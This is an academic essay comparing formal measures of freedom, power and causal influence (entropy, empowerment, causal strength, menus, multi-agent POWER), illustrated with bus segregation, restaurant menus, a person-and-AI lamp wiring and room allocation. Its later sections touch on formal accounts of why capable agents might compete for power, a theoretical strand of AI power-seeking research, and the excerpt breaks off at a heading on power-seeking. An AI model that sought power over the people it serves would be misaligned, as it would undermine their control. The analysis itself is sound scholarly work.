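Why should the answer be a logarithm and not, say, a count or a variance? The reason lies in how choices combine. Take a diner who orders soup half the time and fish and pie a quarter of the time each. We could describe her order as a choice between soup and something else, followed in half of all cases by a choice between fish and pie. We could equally describe it as a choice between fish and something else, followed in three quarters of all cases by a choice between soup and pie. The description is arbitrary, so the total value of choosing should not depend on it. If $h(p)$ is the value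 of a choice between two branches that the diner takes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of soup and fish, this means

$$h(p) + (1-p)\,h\!\left(\frac{q}{1-p}\right) \;=\; h(q) + (1-q)\,h\!\left(\frac{p}{1-q}\right).$$

Mathematicians call this the fundamental equation of information. Apart from terms that belong with the valuation of outcomes, its continuous solutions are multiples of entropy. In the example, both descriptions give 1.5 bits, the first as $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1$ and the second as about $0.81 + \tfrac34 \cdot 0.92$.

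The theorem determines the form of a concern for freedom but not its strength or direction, since $d_i$ can be any real number. A policy maker who is indifferent to control, with every $d_i$ equal to zero, satisfies all six axioms, and so does one who wants people to have as little control as possible. Showing that more control is better therefore requires a separate argument.

Mutual information includes two older measures as special cases. Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, treated freedom and uncertainty as "inextricably entwined" and measured freedom by entropy. Mutual information equals this entropy when a player has perfect control, because the strategy then leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. If the player also chooses all $n$ options equally often, the entropy is $\log_2 n$ bits, which increases with $n$ and therefore ranks menus exactly as the Pattanaik–Xu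 count does.

The measure's basis in older rankings is good evidence that it is about the right subject, but weaker evidence that it is the right measure. Rommeswinkel extends those rankings to new cases in one particular way, and he doesn't claim that the older axioms imply this extension.

### Freedom on the bus

The Montgomery example shows why the extension is useful. Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on 1 December 1955, so refusing was in her opportunity set. A count would give her two options on board, to yield or to refuse, the same number as a white passenger had. A game form that contained only lawful actions would leave out what the drivers did, and one that contained every possible action would include vehicles that nobody built. Neither game form would show how little freedom black passengers had on the bus.

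Behaviour does show it, since only a handful of women refused to give up their seats, and the police arrested them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of black passengers who refuse. If we treat "black passenger" as a role by itself, it has perfect control over two outcomes, standing and jail, and its freedom is the entropy of a choice that people make one way with probability $\varepsilon$. If one passenger in a thousand refuses, that comes to about 0.011 bits. For white passengers who keep their seats half the time and give them up half the time, it is 1 bit. The figure for black passengers is near zero because almost all of them ended up standing. An option that almost nobody dares to take adds little to this measure because it hardly varies the outcome.

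In Rommeswinkel's own calculation there is only one passenger role, and chance decides the race of the person who fills it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of black passengers and $\gamma$ the share of white passengers who yield voluntarily. A strategy is now a plan for both cases. The only plan that settles the outcome by itself is to yield whatever one's race, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma$. Under every other plan race still decides between two outcomes. His formula therefore amounts to

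$$H(\text{outcome}) \;-\; \big[\,1-(1-\varepsilon)\gamma\,\big]\,H(\text{race}).$$

The historical shares are not known, but we can try $\alpha = \gamma = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1000$. The passenger then stands with probability 0.7495, sits with probability 0.25 and goes to jail with probability 0.0005. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.82 bits. Race accounts for about 0.50 bits, and the role accounts for the remaining 0.32. If drivers had respected the law and half of all passengers had chosen to stand whatever their race, the role would have accounted for 1 bit.

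It is also lower than 0.51, the average of the two separate figures, because standing can result from a white passenger's courtesy or a black passenger's fear, so the outcome gives less information about what the person had planned. He regards this as a merit, because the lottery over race is itself objectionable and a simple average would ignore it.

A less appealing feature is that the figure rises with $\varepsilon$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is small. If ten times as many black passengers had refused and gone to jail, the figure for them alone would have risen from 0.011 to 0.08 bits, although neither the rules nor the drivers had changed. He answers that the freedom component does not depend on what the outcomes are, and that a policy maker who thinks jail is terrible should express that through $v_i$. This is consistent, but it means the freedom component cannot be used by itself to identify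 a threat.

### When a popular option arrives

The same reliance on behaviour creates a problem in a much happier setting. A restaurant serves soup and fish, and its customers order them equally often, which gives 1 bit. It then adds a pie so good that 98 per cent of customers order it, while the rest divide equally between soup and fish. The measure becomes

$$0.98\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.98} \;+\; 2 \times 0.01\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} \;\approx\; 0.03 + 0.13 \;=\; 0.16 \text{ bits}.$$

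The new menu contains everything that was on the old one, so anyone who wants soup can still have it. Set inclusion, the only uncontroversial comparison that opportunity-set measures can make, ranks the new menu at least as high as the old one. But the causal measure falls by more than four fifths.

Rommeswinkel could reply that his players are roles in an institution, and that he measures how much control the institution offers to the people who pass through a role, not how much freedom a particular individual has in a particular situation. On that reading, 0.16 bits means that customers as a group now use their choice to bring about much less variety, even though any one customer may have considered all three dishes carefully. A policy maker can still prefer the new menu overall by giving pie a high enough value.

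The reply answers the complaint that the measure misdescribes Rosa Parks, who could refuse and did. It doesn't answer the restaurant example, because "customer" is a role too, and it is hard to believe that the role became less free. Suppose that the menu has only soup and pie and that one customer in a thousand orders soup. The measure gives 0.011 bits, exactly the figure for the black passengers, although the customers choose alike because they like the pie and the passengers did so because they faced jail. No measure that uses only the frequencies of behaviour can distinguish these cases, since the frequencies are the same. For the same reason, the measure assigns no freedom at all to an agent whose behaviour is certain, however many options it has.

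Philosophers of causation know a version of this difficulty. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, argues that the strength of a cause should not depend on how often the cause occurs. The effectiveness of a drug, for example, should not change because a trial assigned it to more of the patients. He prefers a simple difference,

$$p(E \mid C) - p(E \mid \neg C),$$

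which is the probability of the effect $E$ when we intervene to bring about the cause $C$, minus its probability when we intervene to prevent $C$. Ordering fish raises the probability of getting fish from 0 to 1, and it did so both before and after the pie arrived.

So this difference handles the restaurant example, but it covers only one cause and one effect at a time. If a restaurant reliably serves what people order, the difference equals 1 for every dish, whether the menu has two dishes or two hundred. It therefore measures how dependable each choice is, but not how much there is to choose from, which was the reason for measuring freedom.

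### The control an agent could have

Another way to remove the dependence on habits is to measure how much control an agent could exercise if it used its options as informatively as possible. *Empowerment* is the largest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and later outcomes. In information theory, this maximum is the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes mutual information as a measure of factual influence and channel capacity as a measure of potential influence.

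In the restaurant example, empowerment is 1 bit with two dishes and $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, with three, no matter what customers usually order. Adding an option can never reduce empowerment, because the agent can always act as if the option did not exist.

The two-switch example shows how the measure works when somebody else also acts. The AI's switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the person cannot see it. With direct wiring, a person who uses both positions of their own switch equally often creates 1 bit of information, the most that a lamp with two states can carry.

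In the veto wiring, let $q$ be the probability that the person chooses 1. The lamp lights only if the AI's switch is at 1 too, so it lights with probability $q/2$. If the person chose 0, the room is certainly dark. If the person chose 1, the lamp is as uncertain as a coin toss. The mutual information is therefore

$$I(q) = H_2\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right) - q,$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. It is largest at $q = 2/5$, where it equals $0.722 - 0.4$, or about 0.32 bits. The best behaviour favours position 0 slightly, because that is the position with a dependable result. A person who simply used both positions equally often would create almost as much, about 0.31 bits.

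With exclusive-or, the lamp is lit half the time whichever position the person chooses. No value of $q$ makes any difference, so the empowerment is zero.

Empowerment handles the popular pie example, but it loses what made the bus example persuasive. A Black passenger who yields the seat will stand, and one who refuses will go to jail. Each choice reliably leads to a different outcome, so the passenger's empowerment on board is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if the driver were fair and refusing meant keeping the seat. The threat of jail therefore doesn't change empowerment, just as it didn't change the count of options. For an agent with perfect control over $n$ outcomes, empowerment is always $\log_2 n$, so although it avoids depending on habits, it ranks such situations just as the option count does.

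Janzing and colleagues choose factual influence for a more practical reason. Channel capacity gives weight to actions that rarely or never occur, and nobody can estimate their effects well with little data. For example, calculating the empowerment of bus passengers in 1955 would have required estimating from a handful of cases how drivers responded to a refusal.

### One lamp, two causal answers

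The zero for exclusive-or wiring deserves more doubt than it has received so far. Flipping the person's switch always changes whether the lamp is on, which is the most difference anyone could make to the lamp in the ordinary sense.

Janzing and colleagues wanted to measure the strength of a causal link, and they rejected simpler measures partly because of cases like this. They argue that if a link has zero strength, we should be able to delete it from a causal diagram without misdescribing how the variables depend on one another. With exclusive-or, we can't delete the link from the person's switch to the lamp, because we can observe the person's influence at each fixed setting of the AI's switch. That influence disappears only when we average over the AI's settings. The same averaging makes the probability of light equal at the person's two positions, so they also reject the difference between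 those probabilities as a measure.

Their own measure treats a causal link as a wire. They cut it and feed the loose end random values that occur as often as the real ones but are independent of them. The strength of the link is the relative entropy, a measure of difference, between the original probabilities and those after the cut. In one of their examples, people currently request a vaccine for themselves, and cutting the link means giving the same number of doses to people at random, whatever their intentions.

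This is very close to choice removal, which also replaces a choice with a random draw at the same frequencies. The difference lies in what we know when we compare the situations before and after. For the switches, the strength of the link from $h$ to $x$ is the average of

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x\mid h,a)}{\sum_{h'} p(h')\,p(x\mid h',a)},$$

and the AI's setting $a$ appears both above and below the line. In Rommeswinkel's formula it appears in neither place, because he averages over the other players first.

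With exclusive-or, the two settings fix the lamp completely, so the numerator is 1. After the cut, the lamp's state is a coin toss even for someone who knows $a$, so the denominator is 1/2. The logarithm is 1 in every case, and the link has a strength of 1 bit. In the veto wiring the cut changes nothing when the AI's switch is at 0 and costs one bit when it is at 1, which averages to half a bit. If both switches are equally likely to be in either position, the measures compare as follows, in bits:

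| Wiring | Mutual information | Empowerment | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Veto | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp follows the AI's switch alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are a problem for anyone who adopted causal measures because sets of possible outcomes could not distinguish these cases. Mutual information is zero for both, and only causal strength distinguishes them.

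The mutual information of zero still has some merit as a measure. The person in the exclusive-or wiring affects the light but cannot choose whether it is on, because neither switch position reliably turns it on. If the person could see the AI's switch first, they could follow a plan such as "set mine to differ from it", and a person who used that plan half the time and the opposite plan half the time would have 1 bit of control. Mutual information therefore rises when the person can see the AI's switch, whereas causal strength is already at its maximum even when the person cannot.

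Mutual information and causal strength also add up differently. When the person's and the AI's strategies are independent, their mutual information with the lamp adds up to at most the lamp's entropy, so we can think of the two amounts as shares of a limited quantity. With exclusive-or wiring, both shares are zero, even though the two agents together determine the lamp completely. With the same wiring, causal strength gives each agent 1 bit, although the lamp has only 1 bit of entropy. Defining power as causal influence doesn't settle which measure to use, because causal strength is suited to measuring whose action mattered and mutual information to measuring who was able to steer.

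### What people will pay for

Experiments can test whether people care about any of these quantities. In *Freedom, Power and Interference*, Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to find out why people want the right to decide. They distinguished three motives, which were freedom, power over others, and non-interference, meaning the absence of other people's influence over one's own outcomes. A man who goes to a cinema showing only one film has no influence over what he sees, and so no freedom, but nobody interferes with him. They measured influence with the same logarithm as before, but applied it to a person's preferences and the outcomes, because an experimenter can assign preferences at random in a laboratory.

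The 244 participants, mostly students in Cologne, worked in pairs for 20 rounds. Player 1 bid between 0 and 100 points for the right to pick a card. A computer then drew a number from 1 to 100. If the bid was at least that high, Player 1 paid the number drawn and picked the card. Otherwise Player 2 picked one from a different box and nobody paid. Under these rules, Player 1 does best by bidding exactly what the right is worth to them. Each box normally held two cards, one worth more to Player 1 than the other, and players learned which card suited them only after the bidding.

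In two of the three versions, the winner chose between two cards, so winning brought both freedom and non-interference. In half of the rounds, the choice also affected Player 2's earnings, which added power. In the third version, the winner's box held only the card that was better for Player 1, so winning gave Player 1 no choice but still prevented Player 2 from choosing.

Bids were highest in the third version, where they should have been lowest if freedom had value in itself. The median bid over all rounds was 50 points in that version and 40 in each of the others. In one round, the better card paid 100 points and the worse one nothing, so a risk-neutral player who cared only about money would have bid 50. The median bids in that round were 66, 68 and 80. Adding power made no significant difference in the rounds that allowed a direct comparison.

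High bids could simply reflect a dislike of risk, since the winner was sure of the better card, so Neri and Rommeswinkel also had the participants choose between sure payments and matching lotteries. Judging by their bids, players on average valued leaving the decision to another person about 14 points less than the equivalent lottery. After allowing for each player's attitude to risk, the estimated effect of non-interference was 6.7 units of utility (standard error 1.5), while the estimate for freedom was −1.7 (standard error 1.9) and that for power was close to zero. For a player with typical risk aversion in the round with 100 points at stake, losing the right to decide was as bad as losing 35 points of starting money. In a model that let preferences vary between players, the estimated loss was only 10 to 12 points, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its sign.

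There are reasons to be cautious about the null results. Players never learned what their partners wanted, which may have made power feel meaningless, and they may have had little desire to express preferences that a computer had just assigned them. Only 58 per cent of participants initially answered correctly when asked whether a winner paid the bid or the number drawn, though the experimenters corrected the others before play began. Suspicion of the partner is a less convincing explanation, because Player 2 picked the card with the higher payoff for themselves in 98 per cent of cases, and that card was equally likely to be good or bad for Player 1.

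If the result holds up, it counts against using Rommeswinkel's freedom component alone to represent what people value about being in control. That component falls by the same amount whether chance or another person makes an outcome less predictable from one's own strategy. The bidders in Cologne treated the two differently, paying extra to keep another person from influencing the outcome.

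## Option sets that depend on what others do

An agent's opportunity set stops being definite once other people also choose. Causal measures deal with this by not using sets of options. Several economists think a smaller change is enough. They keep the set and make it definite again by adding an assumption about the other people, and their proposals differ in which assumption they add.

### Judging a game form by a single outcome

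An agent that knows what the others can do, but not what they want, can still compare two game forms. Bervoets offers two criteria. The Max criterion compares the best outcome that could occur under each game form. The MaxMin criterion compares what the agent can guarantee under each. The agent finds the worst outcome the others could bring about for each of its own strategies, then picks the strategy whose worst outcome is best.

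In his example, a non-smoker likes other guests to enjoy themselves, so he is happiest if they smoke a little, less happy if nobody smokes, and unhappy if they fill the room with smoke. Suppose the only restaurant, which used to ban smoking, opens a smoking area. He gains freedom by the Max criterion, because his favourite outcome is now possible, but loses freedom by the MaxMin criterion, because he can no longer be sure of a smoke-free meal.

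The axioms behind the two criteria differ mainly in how they treat other people's options. Max requires that giving a neighbour more options never reduces the agent's freedom, and MaxMin requires that doing so never increases it. Bervoets himself finds both requirements too strong. For example, free speech lets the neighbours share useful ideas but also slander people.

Each criterion also depends on only one outcome. In the two-switch example, a person who wants light can guarantee it with direct wiring. With the veto wiring, the best possible outcome is light and the guaranteed outcome is darkness. The same is true of exclusive-or wiring and of a lamp that follows only the AI's switch. So neither criterion separates these three cases for this person, although the person's switch always matters with exclusive-or, sometimes matters with the veto and never matters when the lamp follows only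 the AI's switch. Bervoets suggests that future criteria should add up values over all the outcomes.

He leaves out the neighbours' preferences because he sees no obvious reason why anyone's freedom should change if only the neighbours' tastes change and everybody's options stay the same. But on this view, if a club's rules let members turn anyone away, a legal right to join is worth the same whether the members are friendly or hostile to newcomers.

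### Freedom as the chance of success

The club example suggests that we should ask how likely the others are to prevent an action. In *Freedom, Power, and Success*, Braham (2004) uses this likelihood to measure one specific freedom at a time, such as the freedom to hold a protest.

Braham first asks who prevents an agent from acting. Suppose that in a society of four people, $a$ may do something only if at least two of $b$, $c$ and $d$ consent, and all three refuse. If only one of them had consented, $a$ would still have been one consent short. So no individual prevents $a$, yet $a$ is not free to act. Braham concludes that we should attribute prevention to groups, and he sums up his view as "freedom is membership of powerful coalitions".

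Let $p(S)$ be the probability that exactly the people in group $S$ support the action, and let $W$ contain every group whose support is enough. Braham's measure for agent $i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{S \in W,\; i \in S} p(S)}{\sum_{S:\; i \in S} p(S)},$$

the probability that $i$ succeeds, given that $i$ tries. If $b$, $c$ and $d$ each consent with probability 1/2, independently of one another, at least two of them do so in four of the eight equally likely cases, and $a$'s freedom is 0.5. If each consents with probability 0.9, it is about 0.97.

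Without the condition that $i$ tries, a man whom others drag to Downing Street and force to hold a placard would count as enjoying freedom of expression. But the condition doesn't exclude someone who tries to do what would have happened anyway. In the veto wiring, a person who tries to light the lamp succeeds when the AI's switch is at 1, which is half the time. The same is true if the lamp follows the AI's switch alone. The measure is 0.5 in both cases, although the person makes a difference only in the veto wiring. Braham accepts that success does not require being able to force the outcome. His measure is therefore useful for someone who wants to know what to expect, but it doesn't separate ability from luck.

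### Menus when honesty is the best policy

Basteck and Lojkine keep the assumption that other people's behaviour matters and restore the requirement that the agent's own choice must matter too. They study mechanisms in which every agent reports their preferences and a fixed rule turns the reports into an outcome. Agent $i$'s menu, when the others report $R_{-i}$, is

$$M_i(R_{-i}) = \{\, [\varphi(R_i, R_{-i})]_i \;:\; R_i \in \mathcal{R}_i \,\}.$$

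Here $\varphi$ is the rule, $R_i$ runs over all the preferences $i$ might report, and the square brackets reduce each outcome to $i$'s relevant outcome.

They apply this definition to *strategy-proof* mechanisms, in which no agent can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. This restriction is useful for two reasons. First, honesty is always best for the other agents, so an observer can infer their reports from their preferences without a theory of what they believe or expect. Second, Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when every agent always receives the best item on their own menu. An agent can therefore get that item by reporting their preferences truthfully, without knowing what the others report.

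In a yes/no vote, the expected size of a voter's menu is 1 plus the probability that the voter is decisive. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices, the standard measures of voting power, give this probability under different assumptions about how the others vote. For a single agent, the menu is an ordinary opportunity set, so the approach also includes the older rankings.

Basteck and Lojkine, unlike Bervoets, let a person's freedom depend on what other people want. Braham and Manfred Holler had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, arguing that power is an ability, so we should derive it from the rules alone and not from preferences that describe what people actually do. Basteck and Lojkine reply that they hold fixed only the other agents' preferences. Since they vary the agent's own preferences, the menu still describes what the agent could bring about. This seems right for the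 club, because an applicant whom the members would reject has no real option of joining, whatever the applicant wants.

To measure agent $i$'s power over another agent $j$, we vary $i$'s report as before but list what $j$ might receive. These outcomes form $i$'s menu for $j$. This power need not benefit $i$. Someone who picks a room for its view also determines which rooms are left for the next person, even if they never think about that person.

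### Larger menus and better outcomes

A person without influence may still get everything they want, so we can't tell from someone's menu how well off they are in a given situation. But freedom and welfare match closely when we compare two strategy-proof mechanisms across all situations. One mechanism Pareto-dominates a second if no agent ever prefers the second's outcome and some agent sometimes strictly prefers the first's. Basteck and Lojkine prove that this happens exactly when every agent's menu under the first mechanism always contains everything on their menu under the second, and at least one agent's menu sometimes contains more.

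One half of the proof holds because adding items to a menu never makes its best item worse. For the other half, suppose a new mechanism makes nobody worse off but removes some item $z$ from an agent's menu. The agent might like $z$ best, in which case the old mechanism would deliver $z$ and the new one would not. The agent would then be worse off, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof works only if each outcome could be the agent's favourite. If an agent could never like $c$ best, replacing the menu $\{c\}$ with $\{a, b\}$ might always be an improvement, even though this removes $c$.

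The lamp provides a small example if the person and the AI both care about it. Under the veto wiring, the lamp lights when both agents ask for light. This wiring Pareto-dominates a lamp that is always dark, because it gives each agent a longer menu whenever the other asks for light, and it lights the lamp only when both want light. Changing from veto to direct wiring lengthens the person's menu but shortens the AI's, so neither of these wirings dominates the other.

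It follows that a strategy-proof mechanism cannot be Pareto-improved by another strategy-proof mechanism exactly when nobody's menu can grow without somebody else's shrinking. A dictatorship also meets this condition, because any extra influence for the others would have to come from the dictator, so meeting it is a weaker recommendation than it may seem. To compare mechanisms that distribute freedom differently, we have to look at individual menus.

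### Three rooms and two rules

Kim, Lee and Mia are moving into a house with three rooms, A, B and C, and each cares only about which room they get. Under *serial dictatorship* they choose in a fixed order, with Kim first, Lee second and Mia last. Suppose Lee and Mia both like A best, then B, then C.

| Kim picks | Lee gets | Mia gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | A | C |
| C | A | B |

Kim's menu is {A, B, C}. Her menu for Lee is {A, B} and her menu for Mia is {B, C}, so she can switch each of them between two rooms. Taking Lee and Mia together, she can produce three different results. This matches the number of rooms on her own menu because she can't change her own room without changing somebody else's, or vice versa.

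Under *top trading cycles*, each person starts with a room and may trade it. Kim owns A, Lee owns B and Mia owns C. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite room, who may be themselves. When the pointing forms a loop, the people in it take their favourite rooms and leave, and the others repeat the process with the remaining rooms. Lee now ranks the rooms A, C, B, and Mia ranks them A, B, C.

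| Kim's favourite | What happens | Lee gets | Mia gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kim stays, Lee and Mia swap | C | B |
| B | Kim and Lee swap, Mia stays | A | C |
| C | Kim and Mia swap, Lee stays | B | A |

Kim can now put Mia in any room in the house by changing what Kim reports, and can do the same with Lee. This is surprising because trading among owners looks much more equal than choosing in a fixed order.

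In return, trading gives everyone a chance to choose from all three rooms. Suppose Kim wants B, Lee wants C and Mia wants A. Their pointing forms one loop, and each of them could have had any of the three rooms by choosing where to point. Under serial dictatorship, Mia's menu never has more than one room, whatever anyone wants.

Basteck and Lojkine show that the conflict is general among rules that are efficient and that no group can manipulate by misreporting together. With four or more agents, top trading cycles are the only such rules that can give each agent a complete menu for some preferences of the others. They are also the only ones under which any agent can sometimes decide completely what any other agent gets. Of these rules, only serial dictatorships and a slight extension in which two agents share the initial ownership never let one agent move another between more than two objects.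 So no rule in this class can give each agent a complete menu and also prevent agents from moving one another between more than two objects.

Total freedom doesn't distinguish the rules. If every ranking of the objects is equally likely, the average menu has $(n+1)/2$ items under every rule in the class, or two rooms per person in this house. Under serial dictatorship, the menus always have three, two and one rooms. Under trading, their sizes depend on what people want, though they are also three, two and one when everybody has the same ranking.

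We can also read top trading cycles as a competitive market, in which the people whose initial property is worth most have the longest menus. Pattanaik and Xu observed that a competitive market makes everyone's opportunity set definite. On this analysis, though, it still leaves some people with power over others, and that power comes from property rather than monopoly.

### When honesty does not pay

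Most situations in which people interact are not strategy-proof. Suppose nine people vote on a colour for a door, and red wins ties. Four have voted for red and four for blue. The last voter likes green best, then blue, then red. An honest vote for green leaves a tie, so the door becomes red, while a vote for blue makes it blue. The voter's menu is {red, blue}, but they can get blue only by misreporting their preference, and only if they know or guess how the others voted. The others had the same problem, so their votes may have depended on their guesses as well as their tastes.

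Menus therefore lose both of their advantages, because the others' preferences no longer determine the menu and the agent may not know how to get something that is on it. Itai Sher has studied freedom in such settings. According to Basteck and Lojkine, he starts from a probability distribution over preferences or votes and measures an agent's flexibility. He argues that when there are more than two alternatives and voters can gain by misreporting, measures based on how often a vote is decisive overstate voters' freedom. For example, the last voter on the door has a decisive vote but cannot get green, and may not realise that they have to ask for blue.

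The exclusive-or wiring has a similar but more extreme defect. Suppose the person requests light by setting their switch to 1. If the AI's switch is also at 1, the request produces darkness, so the wiring isn't strategy-proof. The person's menu still contains both outcomes at each setting of the AI's switch, so if we counted menu items anyway, exclusive-or would offer as much freedom as direct wiring.

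Basteck and Lojkine would like their approach extended to cases where others adapt to what an agent does. Economists could then use it to study monopolists, whose power consists largely in how customers and competitors respond to them.

### The best reward against given behaviour

A measure that covers situations of every kind has to say how an agent chooses when the others' actions are uncertain. Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, extended POWER to several agents in this way. In his setting, each player $i$ first draws a type $t_i$, which represents a possible goal. The players then act at the same time, without seeing one another's types. Given a strategy profile $\sigma$, player $i$'s POWER is

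$$\mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_i(t_i, a_i, a_{-i}) \mid t_i, \sigma_{-i} \,\big]\Big].$$

The inner average is the reward that $i$ can expect from action $a_i$ when the others follow their strategies $\sigma_{-i}$. For each goal, the player takes the action with the highest expected reward, and the outer average runs over goals. Turner has since added a warning to the post that it is a mistake to treat the reward signals used in training as an AI's goals, because they change the system without necessarily becoming something it wants. The definition still works if $r_i$ stands for whatever the agent wants.

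For the lamp, suppose the rewards of light and darkness are independent random numbers $\ell$ and $d$, uniform between 0 and 1, and the AI's switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. With direct wiring, the person's POWER is 2/3, as it was for the robot with two doors.

In the veto wiring, position 0 gives $d$ for certain, and position 1 gives light or darkness with equal probability, worth $(\ell + d)/2$. The better of the two is worth

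$$d + \tfrac12 \max(0,\, \ell - d).$$

The average of $d$ is 1/2 and the average of $\max(0, \ell - d)$ is 1/6, so the person's POWER is $1/2 + 1/12$, or 0.583. With exclusive-or, both positions are worth $(\ell + d)/2$, so the person's POWER is 0.5.

We could instead find the best the person could do at each setting of the AI's switch and then average those values. In the veto wiring the result is again 0.583, because a person who wants light should choose position 1 whatever the AI has done. With exclusive-or the result rises by 1/6 to 0.667. That increase is how much the person would gain, on average, by seeing the AI's switch before choosing. In the wirings where honesty is always best, the person gains nothing by seeing it. Strategy-proofness therefore makes the value of having options equal to the value of being able to use them.

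POWER shares a weakness with Braham's measure. Suppose the lamp follows only the AI's switch, but the AI knows what the person wants and always provides it. The person then gets the better outcome every time, and the formula gives 0.667, the same as for direct wiring, although the person's switch does nothing. Stavrianos accepts this implication in his own example, where a team member has the most POWER when the whole team works to maximise that member's reward. A menu would have only one item in the lamp case. POWER would treat the slave of a benevolent master as powerful, which is one of the cases Basteck and Lojkine designed menus to distinguish.

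### When one player's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$, the players' POWERs add up to at least $c$ for any strategy profile. The sum is exactly $c$ if and only if the profile is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

The proof starts with each player's POWER, which is the reward from the best reply to the others and so can't be less than the reward the player actually expects. The expected rewards add up to $c$, so the POWERs add up to at least $c$. The two totals are equal only if every player is choosing a best reply for every goal they might have, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

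Matching pennies is a simple case. Two players each show heads or tails. One of them wins a prize of 1 if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. If the matching player shows heads with probability $p$ and the opponent does so with probability $q$, their POWERs are

$$\max(q, 1-q) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(p, 1-p).$$

At equilibrium, both players show heads or tails with equal probability. Each has a POWER of 1/2, so the total is 1. If both always show heads, the matching player wins and has a POWER of 1. The opponent could win by switching to tails, so it also has a POWER of 1. The total is now 2 because the opponent's POWER includes a win it isn't getting.

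Total POWER is largest when people play badly, because POWER measures what each player could get if only that player changed, and two such changes may be impossible to combine. Two chess beginners can both be in a position to win, though only one of them will. As the players improve, those chances disappear. Stavrianos sees this as a first step towards explaining why capable agents with opposed goals would end up competing for power.

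The theorem supports only part of that idea. A player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula for that player's POWER, so in a game with a single move, players can't gain POWER by moving well and can only reduce the POWER of others. An agent can seek POWER only where present actions change later opportunities, and Stavrianos left that extension for later work. The theorem also assumes the conflict rather than deriving it, because constant-sum rewards make the players' interests completely opposed. At any equilibrium, each player's POWER equals that player's expected reward, so the measure provides no information about ability beyond how well the player does.

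At the other extreme, Stavrianos suspects that if all players have the same rewards, each has as much POWER as they would if the others behaved in the best possible way for them. This can't be true for every strategy profile. Suppose two colleagues each earn 2 if both use a new file format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they use different ones. If both use the old format, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1. Each would have a POWER of 2 if the other switched, so they need to coordinate as well as share rewards.

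### Causing an outcome and being able to avoid it

So far, defenders of option sets have had to fix other agents' behaviour before listing anyone's options. It is then hard to say how having an option differs from having causal influence. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) study this relation formally in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*. They start with a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from others, and turn it into a game in which agents move in the order set by the dependencies among their variables. By default, agents behave as the equations prescribe.

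Their example is a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The car approaches an obstacle, the detector signals it, the assistant brakes, and the car does not crash. A *but-for cause* is one without which the outcome would not have occurred. If the detector had not signalled, the assistant would not have braked and the car would have crashed, so the signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome. In the game, this means the detector had a strategy that leads to a crash, given how the assistant and the driver behave. The driver's failure to brake is not a but-for cause, because the car would still have avoided a crash if the driver had braked.

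Kerkhove and colleagues conclude that a group's choice is a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to avoid that outcome while everyone else followed the causal model. They hold fixed how the others respond but let the others' actions change, so the assistant still reacts when the detector changes its signal.

The "if" half fails for groups with superfluous members. The detector and the driver together could also have produced a crash, if the detector had stayed silent and the driver had kept driving. But under Kerkhove and colleagues' definition, the pair is not a cause, because the detector is enough by itself and a cause must not have superfluous members. They do not check this condition in their proof. The equivalence holds for groups in which every member is needed.

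Other kinds of causes are harder to match with strategies. Suppose the car also has a backup unit that brakes whenever the assistant doesn't. If the assistant brakes, most people would say it prevented the crash. But the backup would have braked if the assistant hadn't, so the assistant alone had no strategy that leads to a crash. Under a broader definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, the assistant's braking is still a cause, because the car would have crashed if the assistant had not braked and the backup had stayed inactive, as it actually did. Kerkhove and colleagues can match such causes with strategies only if they already know which facts to hold fixed, here the backup's inactivity. Their results also cover only deterministic models without feedback loops, in a single known situation.

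Within those limits, the equivalence removes much of the contrast between option sets and causal influence. An agent's choice was a but-for cause of the outcome if and only if the agent's menu had two or more items, because only then could the agent have brought about a different outcome.

The equivalence doesn't tell us how much influence an agent has when the others' behaviour varies. For that, compare the option-based measures with the causal measures for the lamp, where both switches are equally likely to be in either position:

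| Wiring | Average menu size minus 1 | Causal strength (bits) | Multi-agent POWER | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Veto | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.31 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lamp follows the AI's switch alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Average menu size, an option-based measure, agrees exactly with causal strength because, with the AI's setting fixed, the lamp has one bit of entropy if the person can change it and none if not. POWER, also option-based, ranks the four wirings in the same order as mutual information. The two pairs differ because menu size and causal strength describe the person's influence at each setting of the AI's switch and then average, while POWER and mutual information average over the AI's settings first. The disagreement about exclusive-or therefore depends on what the person is assumed to know, and it occurs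 among both option-based and causal measures.

The remaining difference concerns the agent's own behaviour. The restaurant's popular pie lowered the mutual information between customers' choices and their meals, but it lengthened the menu and, with independent uniform rewards, raised POWER. As long as the others' behaviour stays the same, a new option can never shorten a menu or lower POWER, whatever the agent usually does. Nor can it lower empowerment, which is a causal measure. The pie example is therefore an objection to measuring influence by an agent's habits, not to measuring it causally.

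## How far power-seeking follows from any of these measures

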